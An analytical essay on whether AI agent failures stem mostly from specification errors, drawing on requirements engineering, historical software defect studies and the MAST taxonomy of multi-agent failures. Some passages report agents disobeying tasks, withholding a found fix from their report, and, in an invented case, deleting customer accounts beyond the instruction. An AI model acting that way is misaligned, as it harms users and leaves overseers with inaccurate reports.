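# Do specification errors cause most failures of AI agents?

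## The claim, and where an error can enter an agent's work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending mail, and acts on the results. People give an agent a specification, meaning the stated instructions, constraints and acceptance criteria for its work. A *specification error* is a failure that would have occurred even if the agent had followed the specification perfectly. An *execution error* is a failure in which the agent departed from a specification that would have given the wanted result. The difference matters when deciding what to check. People can examine the specification or plan before the agent acts (*specification review*), or the agent's actions and results, by eye or with automatic checks (*output review*).

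Programmers are running short of time to check code. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Ankit Jain (2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that teams that use AI heavily merge 98% more changes into their code and spend 91% more time on review. Jain, who runs a company that sells tools to engineering teams, concludes that people should read the specification instead of the code.

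### Spec-driven development

The working method behind this proposal is spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes it as a reversal of the usual practice, because the specification becomes the source of truth and people or machines derive the code from it. In Spec Kit, GitHub's open-source toolkit for the method, the agent turns a short prompt into a detailed specification of behaviour, drafts a technical plan, breaks the plan into tasks, and writes the code task by task. A person reviews and corrects the result of each step before the next begins. Piskala gives the example of a developer who asks for photo sharing in an app. From that phrase alone, an agent has to guess the file formats, the size limit and who may delete what. A specification might state that photos must be JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, and that only the uploader may delete them. The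 developer need not write the specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, points out that in Spec Kit the agent drafts it and the developer reviews it.

None of this requires anyone to stop reading code. Piskala's method still includes checking the code against the specification and the plan, so the claim about review is stronger than the method requires.

### The claim and its two premises

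The strongest published form of the claim comes from Monperrus (2026), who writes in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* that in teams "specification review replaces code review as the primary quality gate". Monperrus bases this on an experiment in which a language model wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent, covering its command-line interface, its handling of tools and errors, and the loop in which it works. Given the specification and a one-line prompt, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, implemented it as a single Python file that worked without manual edits. The new agent, given the same specification and prompt, then produced a second working agent. If the text is enough to regenerate the program, then the code is disposable, and a mistake in the text will recur in every program made from it. On this view, engineers should focus on reviewing the specification, which they can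 read in under five minutes.

McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, puts it more bluntly, as a rule at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), at Meta, are more careful in *AfterVibe*. They had a model recover specifications from 72 coding sessions, and a second agent rebuilt each program from its specification alone. The rebuilt programs averaged 5.06 out of 6 on a scale that combined tests with a model's judgement. Paltenghi and Chandra suggest that specifications could become the main thing people review, but they leave it to future work to test how well that goes.

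Monperrus's experiment is good evidence that a capable agent can carry out a short, clear specification. It is weak evidence about failures because it consists of two successes. The failures Monperrus mentions are execution errors, in which earlier or smaller models produced programs that were invalid or behaved wrongly. Monperrus also had to review the output, checking both programs by hand against the specification, to know that they were correct. Monperrus leaves open whether the technique would work with a specification of 10,000 words.

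*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) defends a more limited version of the claim. Zietsman criticizes the practice of having one AI model review code that another has written. Without an independent statement of intent, the reviewing model can only compare the code with itself, and models with similar training tend to miss the same things. Zietsman proposes an executable specification, a set of scenarios ("given this, when that happens, then this must result") that a program can run as tests. Three small experiments used fifteen Python functions, each with one planted bug. Models that reviewed the code without a specification found the textbook mistakes every time but missed some that were mistakes only by the conventions of a particular trade. One function broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's principal diagnosis, and four models missed it in five runs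 each. The scenarios caught every bug, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were, unlike people who write ordinary specifications.

This version is limited by its treatment of wrong specifications. When a specification is wrong, Zietsman writes, "the pipeline confirms the wrong thing", and the way to find out is to test with users and watch how they use the product. Zietsman does not promise that somebody who reads the specification will see the mistake.

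The strong form of the claim assumes both that most failures begin in the specification and that reviewers can find them there. Either premise could be true without the other. Suppose 90% of failures began in specifications and the rest in execution, but reviewers noticed only a tenth of the specification failures. Specification review would then prevent 9% of all failures, while an output review that caught every execution error and nothing else would prevent 10%.

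Jain does not seem to rely on the premise that most failures begin in the specification. Jain concedes that language models "frequently" deviate from commands, so the proposal adds tests, narrow permissions and a second agent that looks for faults in the first one's work. In a later reply to critics, Aviator's *I said code review was dead*, Jain makes people responsible for the constraints, the acceptance criteria and the decision about what ships automatically, and does not expect anybody to drop code review overnight. In effect, people review the specification and machines review the output. This may well be sensible, but whether it works depends on the quality of the automatic checks.

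In one detailed case, an agent made many errors in both the specification and the code. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes how the agent reworked 189 files of a 717,725-line program with no human review of the code. The agent wrote a specification, audited it against the existing program in fourteen rounds, and made about 85 corrections to it. With the specification frozen, the agent wrote the new code, audited it against the specification in seventeen rounds, and made 116 corrections to the code. Abenhaïm then used the program for about thirty sessions and saw no bugs.

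These counts are weak evidence because they come from one task, the agent did the counting, and Abenhaïm's company distributes the agent. A correction to a draft is also much less serious than a failure that reaches a customer. Still, after fourteen rounds of work on the specification, the code needed more than a hundred corrections to match it. Abenhaïm only skimmed the specification, so human review of it can't explain the good outcome.

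### What must hold for the result to be right

Requirements engineering is the study of how to work out what a system must do. "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, gave the field an exact, three-part account of these questions. In Zave's summary, the paper's lesson is that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

- The *requirement*, R, is what the person wants to be true of the world when the work is done, whether or not anybody has said it.
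- The *specification*, S, is what the person asks of the machine.
- The *environment assumptions*, W, are beliefs about the surroundings that must hold for S to give the wanted result.

R and S express wishes. W is a claim of fact, about the world as it is "without or in spite of the machine", in the wording of the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. The relation between them is

W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that one can deduce R from W and S together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, who writes E for W, insists that the deduction should need no further knowledge of the environment. If it does need more, somebody has left a fact out of W. There is also a condition on the builder's side: the program, or in this case the agent's behaviour, must satisfy S. When W is true, R follows from W and S, and the agent satisfies S, the person gets R.

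Software can satisfy its specification exactly and still fail if an assumption in W is false. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* imagines a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to set off. On a hot day, the air conditioning starts, the engine speeds up, and the controller releases the brake.

The scheme fits language models less well in two ways. First, Zave and Jackson had in mind specifications precise enough for a programmer to implement without knowing the surroundings. With learned systems S becomes informal too, as Godfrey, Berry and Trefler teach their students at Waterloo in *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023), so people can disagree about whether an action satisfied it. Second, the machine is no longer deterministic. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which adapts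 Jackson's ideas to agents, treats the agent as a "stochastic machine", meaning that the same text may lead to different actions on different runs. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the agent will satisfy S next time.

The relation implies that if the person does not get what they wanted, at least one of four errors has occurred: (1) R left out part of what the person wants, (2) W was false, (3) W was true but R didn't follow from W and S, or (4) the agent didn't satisfy S.

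### An invented case: deleting the inactive accounts

A company sells an online booking calendar to hairdressers. Its operations manager wants to stop paying to store the data of customers who have left, and gives this instruction to an agent that has access to the customer database:

> Delete every customer account with no login in the past twelve months. Do not delete accounts with unpaid invoices. When you have finished, check that no other account with a last login more than twelve months ago remains.

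**R was never fully stated.** The manager would want departing customers to get an email and thirty days to download their records. The colleague who used to do this job always sent the email, so the manager didn't think to mention it. The agent deletes 4,000 accounts overnight without emailing any of the customers. An *unstated preference* is a requirement that a person holds but leaves out of the specification.

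**W is false.** The manager believes that everyone who uses the calendar logs in to it. But some salons connected the calendar to their own websites two years ago and have taken bookings that way ever since without logging in. Their accounts look abandoned, so the agent deletes them. The instruction would have been a good one if the manager's belief had been true.

**S does not secure R.** The manager knows that a chain of salons has one owner account with staff accounts under it, that owners rarely log in, and that deleting an owner account also deletes its staff accounts. All of this is true, and the twelve-month rule was meant to protect people who still use the service. But the manager never put these facts together. The agent deletes one owner account, and forty hairdressers lose their calendars.

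**The agent departs from S.** It writes a database query using twelve weeks instead of the instructed twelve months, so a customer who last logged in five months ago loses everything.

Then there is the check in the instruction's last sentence. It passes every time. It passes even after the twelve-week mistake, because an agent that deletes too much leaves no old accounts behind. *Verification* means checking the result against the specification, and a fuller verification would have caught this mistake, for instance by looking for recent logins among the deleted accounts. But no verification could have caught the missing email, the website connections or the owner accounts, since it takes the manager's text as its standard. That calls for *validation*, which means checking the result against what the person wanted. Where the checks test something other than what the person wanted, and a wrong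 result passes, there is a *validation gap*. (Usage varies. The phase that Piskala names "validate" mainly asks whether the code meets the specification, which is verification.)

The case also shows that whether reviewers can find specification errors is a separate question. A colleague who read the manager's three sentences might well ask about a warning email. Only somebody who knows how the database handles owner accounts would notice the problem with them. The text doesn't mention the website connections, and a reviewer who shared the manager's belief about logins would approve it.

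### Would a perfect executor have done better?

A failure is a specification error if even a perfect executor of the text would not have produced the wanted result, and an execution error otherwise. Taken one at a time, the missing email, the website connections and the owner accounts are specification errors, and the twelve-week query is an execution error.

The counterfactual test helpfully avoids a distinction that experts draw in different ways. Godfrey and colleagues discuss an airliner that overran a wet runway. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when sensors showed that the wheels were turning, but the wheels slid on the water without turning. The developers had assumed that a plane moving along a runway has turning wheels, so W was false. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge this in their slides, but locate the error in the step from the requirements to the specification. Van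 Lamsweerde blames the assumption for what appears to be the same accident, an Airbus A320's landing at Warsaw. The test gives the same result either way, because perfect software would also have refused the pilot reverse thrust.

Other cases are harder because two errors occur in one run. Suppose that the agent wrote "twelve weeks" and that the website connections existed too. The salons with connections would have lost their accounts anyway, while the customer who logged in five months ago lost an account only because of the agent. The test can sort these losses customer by customer, but it can't give the whole run a single *root cause*, the one origin that a study assigns to a failure under its own rules. Researchers who assign one cause per run therefore have to choose between the two errors, and the facts don't determine which is right.

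Sometimes the agent should have asked. Suppose the manager had written only "delete the inactive accounts". A literal executor would have picked some meaning of "inactive" and gone ahead, while a good contractor would have asked what it meant. If an agent guessed wrong, the same text and deletions would count as an execution error if perfect execution includes asking when the text has several reasonable readings, and as the manager's specification error if it doesn't.

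The error could also be the agent's failure to look. Suppose the database has a column for the latest booking right beside the one for the latest login, so that one glance would have shown that 300 "inactive" accounts had bookings from yesterday. Paltenghi and Chandra distinguish between facts an agent can discover from its surroundings and "undiscoverable facts", which a specification has to contain. One of their examples is a tool that deletes leftover records. Its recovered specification had to give the meaning of four status codes and state that the usual limit on the rate of writing did not cover a certain service. An agent that rebuilt the tool from this specification met all twelve of the conditions the researchers checked. An agent that worked from the developer's own summary of the change, which lacked such details, met three.

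By that standard, it was the agent's job to find the booking dates and the manager's to state the thirty days' notice. This division seems fair, but it doesn't settle every case. Some facts can be found only by reading the whole codebase, and it is unclear how much of it a perfect executor would read. The standard can also conflict with plain obedience. The manager explicitly wrote that accounts with no login in twelve months should be deleted, so an agent that noticed the bookings and spared those 300 accounts would have broken the specification but done what the manager wanted.

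So the answer depends on how much sense and knowledge we assume the perfect executor has. With enough of both, it would produce the right result even from "tidy up the customer list", and no failure would ever count as a specification error. A strictly literal executor would produce the right result from very few instructions, because, as Jackson observes, any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Two researchers could agree on what happened in the same hundred failures and still arrive at very different shares of specification errors. Such a percentage means little unless we know which executor the researchers assumed.

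## Where defects in software and control systems begin

Engineers were classifying failures by origin decades before AI agents existed. They traced about 5% to 50% of failures to the requirements or the specification, depending on the study. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

### Accidents with control systems

One of the best-known figures comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses incidents in which a control system failed, and HSE has left the analysis unchanged since the first edition of 1995. There are 34 incidents, including amputations, gas releases and a drilling rig that tilted. FM Link's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), an article for facilities managers, gives the breakdown by primary cause:

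- inadequate specification, 44%
- changes after commissioning (after the system had entered service), 20%
- design and implementation, 15%
- operation and maintenance, 15%
- installation and commissioning, 6%

Specification is clearly the largest category, with 15 of the 34 incidents, but it isn't a majority. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from roughly 29% to 61%. This interval assumes that HSE drew the incidents at random, but HSE presents them as case studies of obvious, preventable defects, so it may well have preferred incidents with a clear lesson.

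The categories are also phases in a system's life, which don't always correspond to kinds of mistake. An engineer who alters a system after commissioning may specify the change badly or make mistakes in carrying out a good specification, and both errors count as "changes after commissioning". If all seven incidents in that category began with a badly specified change, the specification share would be 65%.

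Later writers have stretched the HSE study's result. FM Link says that about three-fifths of control system failures are built in before operation begins. Reaching that figure requires adding design and implementation failures to specification failures, which brings in systems whose builders had a good specification and didn't follow it. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) calls the HSE study one of the most cited publications on functional safety, and repeats that most failures had their roots in decisions made before construction. Another IPESearch article describes the 44% as "incorrect equipment specified for the application". That is much narrower than the article's own classification scheme, which puts under specification both what a safety function must do and how reliably it must do it.

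### Do requirements cause half of all software defects?

A popular estimate is that half of software defects are related to requirements. CMCrossroads' *What Is the Cost of a Requirement Error?* advises managers to assume 50% if they have no measurements of their own. It credits the Chaos Report, a textbook by Dean Leffingwell and "industry surveys" that it doesn't name, so the figure can't be fully traced. But two early studies measured shares close to half, and the figure may well have started with them.

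*An analysis of errors and their causes in system programs* (Endres, 1975) classified errors found during internal testing of DOS/VS, an IBM operating system. According to *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982), 46% of them involved a misunderstanding of what a module (a part of the program) was supposed to do.

Basili and Perricone then found that 48% of the errors in a program for planning satellite missions fell into two classes, "requirements incorrect or misinterpreted" and "functional specification incorrect or misinterpreted". The program had about 90,000 lines. From August 1977 to May 1980, the programmers filled in a form for each change they made, and whoever identified an error chose its class from a list. The researchers counted 215 errors in 96 of the 370 modules.

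Because of the "or", the form puts two kinds of error in the same class. Suppose a specification correctly gives an altitude in kilometres and the programmer reads it as miles. That is an execution error, because anyone who followed the text perfectly would have got it right. If the person who wrote the specification put miles by mistake, it is a specification error. True specification errors could therefore make up nearly all of the 48% or very little of it. Endres's 46%, at least as Basili and Perricone describe it, consists of misunderstandings, so it is even weaker evidence that the texts were wrong.

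By the end of their paper, Basili and Perricone are calling their 48% "the majority of errors detected". Their own comparison counts against their suggestion that the result holds in any environment. In a more typical satellite ground-support program from the same organisation, 72% of the non-clerical errors lay in the design of a single component. Their explanation for the difference is sensible. The developers knew ground-support software well, and its requirements were fairly stable. The planning program was a new kind of application for them, its requirements kept changing, and they built much of it by modifying modules from other systems. The modified modules account for 28 of the 48 percentage points.

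So the popular figure is roughly right for two projects, if misreadings count as requirements defects. I don't expect it to hold elsewhere, and other estimates are much lower. Jones (2021), in *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering*, estimates that errors in requirements make up about 20% of all software defects.

### How far back to trace a defect

*Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports a survey of the developers of a system at AT&T with more than a million lines of code. When testing turned up a problem, someone opened a modification request. Perry and Stieg asked the person who had handled each request where the problem came from, and 68% of the questionnaires came back. Requirements accounted for 4.9% of the requests, design for 10.6% and coding for 18.2%.

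The other two-thirds were mostly faults in the test environment, mistakes in testing, duplicates, and reports where nothing was wrong with the software. If we leave all these out, the requirements share rises from 5% to 15%, because the same number of requirements faults is divided by a smaller total.

In a second survey, Perry and Stieg asked developers about the underlying causes of the design and coding faults. The developers blamed incomplete or ambiguous requirements for 7.4% of these faults and incomplete or ambiguous designs for another 35%. Both groups had counted as design or coding faults in the first survey. The table below moves them step by step to the specification side, assuming that the second survey's percentages apply to all the design and coding faults in the first.

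| What we count as a specification defect | Share |
|---|---|
| Requirements faults, as a share of all modification requests | 5% |
| Requirements faults, as a share of requirements, design and coding faults | 15% |
| Also design and coding faults blamed on incomplete or ambiguous requirements | 21% |
| Also design and coding faults blamed on incomplete or ambiguous designs | 51% |

The most relevant row for an agent depends on what the person gives it. If the person states only the requirements and the agent works out the design, a gap in the design is the agent's mistake, and 21% is the closest match. If the person writes or approves a detailed plan, a gap in the plan is a specification error, and the last row is closer. None of these numbers is very reliable, because the developers answered one to nine months after fixing the fault and management did not let Perry and Stieg check the answers.

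The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarizes Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of safety-related software errors in spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, all from integration and system testing. Lutz asked "why?" three times about each error.

1. *What was wrong with the program?* In 52% of the Voyager errors and 47% of the Galileo errors, a function was present but did not follow the functional requirements. On this evidence alone, about half of the errors look like execution errors.
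2. *What human error led to the fault?* For most kinds of fault, the main answer was that developers had failed to recognize or understand a requirement. Faults at the interfaces between components came mainly from poor communication between teams.
3. *What flaw in the process made the human error likely?* Where developers had failed to recognize a requirement, the requirement was missing in nearly half the cases.

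A researcher who stopped at the first question would blame the code for many errors that a researcher who went on to the third would blame on the specification. Causes can also be traced further back. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (Cramer, 2022) reviews a 1991 analysis of about 700 errors in measuring and control products. Its causal chain runs from bad management through flaws in the working system to human error, the program fault and the failure. HSE's *Investigating accidents and incidents* advises investigators that root causes are generally failings of management, planning or organisation, and by that standard hardly any failure begins in the specification or the code.

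The counterfactual test avoids this regress because it depends only on whether perfect execution of the text would have given the wanted result. But applying it requires knowing what the text was and what the person wanted, and a defect record often contains neither.

### Code that nobody wrote

Omissions are especially hard to classify as programming or specification errors. In *Persistent Software Errors*, Robert Glass of Boeing examined two large software systems for military aircraft and found that the most common type of error to survive into operation was omitted logic. The code was too simple for the situations it had to handle. Such an omission can be blamed on a programmer who didn't think hard enough or on a specification that didn't mention those situations.

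Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, faces the problem directly. Prokop and two assessment teams at NASA collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly. For each one they asked whether some additional code would have averted it. The answer was yes in 40% of the incidents. They put only 16% down to programming mistakes of the traditional kind, such as timing errors between processes or a mistyped keyword. (NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a bulletin on the same incidents, says 18%.)

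Prokop doubts that the 40% is the share of incidents that began in the requirements, because requirements documents in practice are never detailed enough to have prevented many of these errors. For example, during the F-22 fighter's first deployment in 2007, the aircraft's software failed at the international date line. Prokop suspects that a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem than writing a requirement that calculations must allow for crossing the date line.

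I think Prokop is right to hesitate. An engineer who knows what the aircraft is for could be expected to think of the date line without a written requirement, but a literal executor could not. So the classification again depends on which executor we assume, and the same may be true of most of the 40%. Prokop leaves the ultimate root causes to further study. The incidents also all left a public record, so they probably overrepresent spectacular failures.

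### What reaches service

The studies so far mix faults that developers caught with failures that did damage. Records from a NASA mission with over two million lines of code allow a comparison of the two. *Exploring the missing link* (Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, 2012) covers 1,257 reports that the mission's software did not, or might not, conform to a requirement, and for which repairs were complete. Calculated from the paper's percentages, requirements faults and coding faults each caused about a third. *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data* (Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, 2009) had already found that these two types and data problems were the most common in two large projects.

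The mission's analysts had to choose one root cause for each report. If a missing requirement led to a coding error, they recorded a requirements fault. So requirements faults were as common as coding faults only under a rule that favoured requirements.

*Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2016) examined about 2,500 reports from this mission. Only 3% came from failures in orbit, and coding faults caused 53% of those failures, well ahead of other causes. Coding faults also caused almost half of the safety-critical failures, both before and after launch. The orbital figure is based on only about 75 failures, but it points in the opposite direction from HSE's.

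The likely reason is that the engineers had already caught most of the mission's requirements faults. In 59% of the cases with a requirements fault, they fixed it by changing only the requirements documents. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova infer from this that the engineers usually found such faults before anyone wrote the code. Analysis found more faults than testing did for every fault type except coding.

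Suppose a project begins with 100 requirements faults and 100 coding faults, and its engineers catch 95 of the requirements faults and 80 of the coding faults. Requirements faults then make up 5 of the 25 that remain, or 20%, down from half at the start. A low share of requirements faults in service may therefore mean that specification review worked. HSE counted only incidents, so we can't tell from its figures how many specification errors were caught earlier.

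It is also hard to say whether defects in safety-critical software begin in different places from those in other software. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to begin in inadequate requirements, and other errors more often in design. In the later NASA records, coding is the leading cause of safety-critical failures. The two results may not conflict, since Lutz traced each error back through several steps and the later analysts picked one type from a list. But they are a poor basis for a general rule that dangerous failures come from specifications.

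### Bugs and requests

Anyone classifying defects must first decide which reports describe one. In "It's not a bug, it's a feature" (2013), Herzig and colleagues reviewed more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects by hand. They judged that about a third of the reports filed as bugs were something else, such as requests for new features or documentation changes. The Shape of Code's *Example of an initial analysis of some new NASA data* (2025) suggests that about 40% of the faults reported in open-source software are really enhancement requests.

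A request for new behaviour can be a specification error, in which the program does what its developers intended but the user wants something different. Researchers who discard such requests may be discarding evidence of unstated preferences. Basili and Perricone, for example, counted only corrections of errors, which were 62% of the changes to their program. The other 38% included changes to the specification, some of which may have repaired a specification that was wrong from the start. The NASA studies likewise cover only departures from requirements. Basili and Perricone and the NASA studies may therefore understate the share of errors that come from the specification.

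Researchers who keep the requests but look only at how developers dealt with them make a different error. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova point out that open-source projects seldom track changes to anything other than source code, so a study that infers the cause of a bug from its repair will find coding errors almost everywhere. The NASA mission did track the other changes, and 18% of the failures that engineers repaired only in the code were due to faults in the requirements or the design. Jones gives the example of the Y2K problem, in which programs couldn't handle dates after 1999. Programmers had to repair the code, but in Jones's view the problem began as an explicit and dangerous user requirement.

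### How high could the share be?

The next table compares narrow and broad readings of the studies that allow an overall estimate. For the NASA mission, the broad reading also includes integration faults that engineers fixed by correcting only the requirements documents. The software directly used lists of commands and values from those documents, so a wrong entry could cause a failure even if the code had no errors.

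| Study | What the researchers counted | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 34 incidents with control systems | 44% | 65%, if every later change was badly specified |
| Endres | Errors in internal testing of an operating system | Unknown | 46%, including misunderstandings |
| Basili and Perricone | 215 errors in a satellite planning program | Unknown | 48%, including misinterpretations |
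| Perry and Stieg | Modification requests for one release | 5% | 51%, including gaps in the design |
| Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova | 1,257 departures from requirements | About 34% | About 50%, including wrong commands and values |

On the broad reading, specifications account for roughly half of the recorded failures in most of these studies. HSE's share rises well above that only under an untested assumption. These figures justify taking specifications seriously, but they don't support the premise that most failures begin there. Counting the requests that researchers left out could raise the share, and excluding the misreadings they included could lower it considerably.

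### What carries over to agents

The finding that applies best to AI agents is that people leave things out. In Perry and Stieg's survey, 17.8% of the answers about underlying causes were "lack of knowledge", which the questionnaire explained as something the developer "did not know that I needed to know". The people who instruct agents have the same limitation, and few of them prepare their instructions as carefully as NASA does. Even with careful preparation, engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during and after deployment, as Lutz and Mikulski (2004) observe in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*. Reviewers cannot find a requirement in advance if people will only learn of it by using the system.

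The rate at which omissions lead to failures carries over less easily to agents. Human programmers repair many omissions without leaving a record, by asking a colleague what a sentence means or remembering what went wrong last year. At AT&T, developers informally settled the problems they met during the architecture, design and coding phases, and the tracking system never recorded them. The old figures therefore count only the omissions that programmers did not repair in these ways. Lutz's interface faults suggest how much conversation helps, since they came overwhelmingly from miscommunication between teams rather than within them. An agent that starts with only a written instruction seems more like a separate team than a colleague on the same team. If so, omissions should cause more failures with agents than they did with programmers, unless the agent asks for the missing facts or finds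 them itself.

Agents' execution errors also arise differently from programmers', because an agent may handle the same text differently on each run, while a programmer who has understood a requirement will usually continue to understand it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write many versions of one program, a technique called N-version programming, and tested them on a million inputs. Fourteen of the programs gave incorrect outputs. The Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reanalyses the data.

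Repeating a task like this costs much less with agents than with human teams, and it could help separate specification errors from execution errors. If an agent fails on one run in ten, the specification was probably good enough and the failure is an execution error. If it fails in the same way every time, the specification may be at fault, but implementers can also share a weakness. Prokop cites an older experiment by Brilliant and colleagues, in which separately written programs for one specification failed together more often than expected by chance. Agents that run on the same model may well share even more weaknesses.

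The results may also depend on who assigns the blame. Basili and Perricone relied on forms that programmers had filled in, and Perry and Stieg on answers from the developers who had handled the requests. Some of these people may have preferred to blame the specifications they were carrying out. With agents, the judge is more often the person who wrote the instruction, or a researcher reading a log. A person who wrote a vague instruction has an obvious reason to blame the agent. This alone could make the share of failures blamed on specifications smaller for agents than for programmers, even if the failures were the same.

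The largest gap in the analogy is that most of the software studies count defects in a finished program, not damage that programmers did while writing it. An agent can write correct code but delete a database in the process, so it is an operator as well as a programmer. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova excluded operator errors, which made up only 2.8% of all reports in their data. In Prokop's collection of serious incidents, 11% came from commands or other operator input. One was an erroneous command in 1982 that cut off communication with the Viking 1 spacecraft and ended its mission.

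## How studies of failed agent runs sort their causes

An agent leaves a log of what it read, wrote and did, so researchers can trace a failure more closely than was possible in most of the older software studies. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from systems in which several agents work together and sorted the failures into 14 modes. They call their scheme the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

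Even on a very broad reading of MAST's categories, specification errors make up just under half of the failures it records, and a quarter or less is more plausible. Popular articles cite MAST as evidence that the share is 79%, which its data don't support. Data from a later Microsoft study give a share between 12% and 34%.

### How MAST works

The seven systems ran mostly on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents that play the chief executive, the programmer and the tester. In another, a supervising agent directs other agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. The tasks came from standard benchmarks and included programming small games, solving arithmetic problems and fixing bugs in open-source software.

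To find the failure modes, annotators read about 150 logs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, without a fixed list of categories. Three annotators then labelled five logs independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators' first attempt gave a kappa of 0.24. They then redefined, merged, split and dropped modes until they reached a consensus, and labelled two new sets of five logs. These gave kappas of 0.92 and 0.84, which average to the published 0.88. OpenAI's model o1 then did the rest of the labelling, after reaching a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

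MAST's percentages are shares of all labels, and a run can receive several, so a run with seven labels counts seven times. In 400 of the runs, the same two systems used one of two open models. CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, averaged 6.9 labels per run, and Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.5. Runs by weaker models therefore have more influence on the totals.

A run can also have a label and still succeed. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of MetaGPT, another imitation software company. Agents disobeyed the task in a third of the successful runs and a sixth of the failed ones. These proportions are consistent with a sample of 12 successes and 18 failures, which is too small to show that disobedience was more common in successful runs.

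### Where the 79% comes from

The name of MAST's largest category has changed several times. An earlier workshop paper, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had a category called "specification ambiguities and misalignment". Early versions of the main study used "specification and system design failures" and then "specification issues", with 41.8% of the labels. In October 2025, Cemri and colleagues renamed the category "system design issues" and reported its share as 44.2%.

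Molisha Shah (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems*, attributes 79% of breakdowns to two categories from the earlier figures, "specification problems" (41.77%) and "coordination failures" (36.94%). Shah works for Augment Code, which sells a tool for spec-driven development, and the article recommends that tool as the remedy.

A year later, Hayes (2026) left coordination out of the headline *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, although the article's text mentions it. Hayes also says the logs are from production systems, when they came from benchmark tasks. The article describes the remaining 21% as infrastructure or model problems, but that category covers agents that checked their work badly or stopped too early.

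A better specification would prevent few of the failures in the coordination category. The category's most common failure mode, with 13.2% of all labels in the October version, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions. In one example, an agent worked out how to fix a bug and then left the solution out of its report to the agent planning the work.

### Re-sorting the 14 modes

The "system design issues" that make up 44.2% of the labels are:

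- repeating steps, 15.7%
- not knowing when to stop, 12.4%
- disobeying the task, 11.8%
- losing the conversation history, 2.8%
- disobeying the assigned role, 1.5%

None of the five definitions requires a mistake in the instructions. An agent can disobey the task only if the task stated a requirement. For example, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", and ChatDev built one that requires pairs of coordinates instead.

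The table below re-sorts all 14 modes by the counterfactual test. This grouping is an interpretation of the definitions and examples given by Cemri and colleagues, who sorted the modes differently.

| How the mode fares on the test | Modes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | Disobeying the task or the role, losing the history, restarting the conversation, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against its own reasoning, checking incorrectly | 50.8% |
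| Specification error, unless a perfect executor would have asked | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Specification error only if the instructions did not make clear when the work was done | Not knowing when to stop, stopping too early | 18.6% |
| Specification error only if an agent needs to be told not to repeat itself and to check its work fully | Repeating steps, missing or incomplete checks | 23.9% |

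The specification share is 6.8% if only the failures to ask count, 25% if the third row is added, and 49% if the fourth row is added as well.

The top of this range is too high. Hayes argues that agents repeat steps because the specification doesn't tell them when to stop. That may explain some cases, but a competent agent doesn't need to be told not to repeat a step. On incomplete checks, Cemri and colleagues report that many of the checking agents did only superficial checks even though their prompts asked for thorough ones.

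Even 6.8% could be too high, because an agent can fail to ask when the user's instruction has nothing wrong with it. In the example that Cemri and colleagues give, a user wanted five-star ratings for every song in their Spotify playlists, and the agent used the account password when it needed an access token.

Some of the failures to stop look like specification errors in text that the user never sees. One arithmetic problem asked about gift bows without giving the amount of ribbon, and the solving agent correctly concluded that it had too little information. The other agent kept sending a standard message telling it to continue, and a solver that always obeyed would never have stopped. The mistake is in that message, which the system's developers wrote, so a review of the user's request would not have found it.

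### Does disobedience reflect bad instructions?

Cemri and colleagues argue that an agent's disobedience can come from badly designed roles and workflows or a poor user prompt, as well as from a weak model. They think a well-designed system should be able to work out what the user wants from a short but clear request.

An example in "Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" suggests that the user's wording often isn't the problem. The researchers asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game with a new five-letter word each day, and it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. When they added to the prompt that there should be no fixed word bank, ChatDev used a fixed list again and made new errors. At least the second failure was an execution error, because the prompt had ruled out a fixed list.

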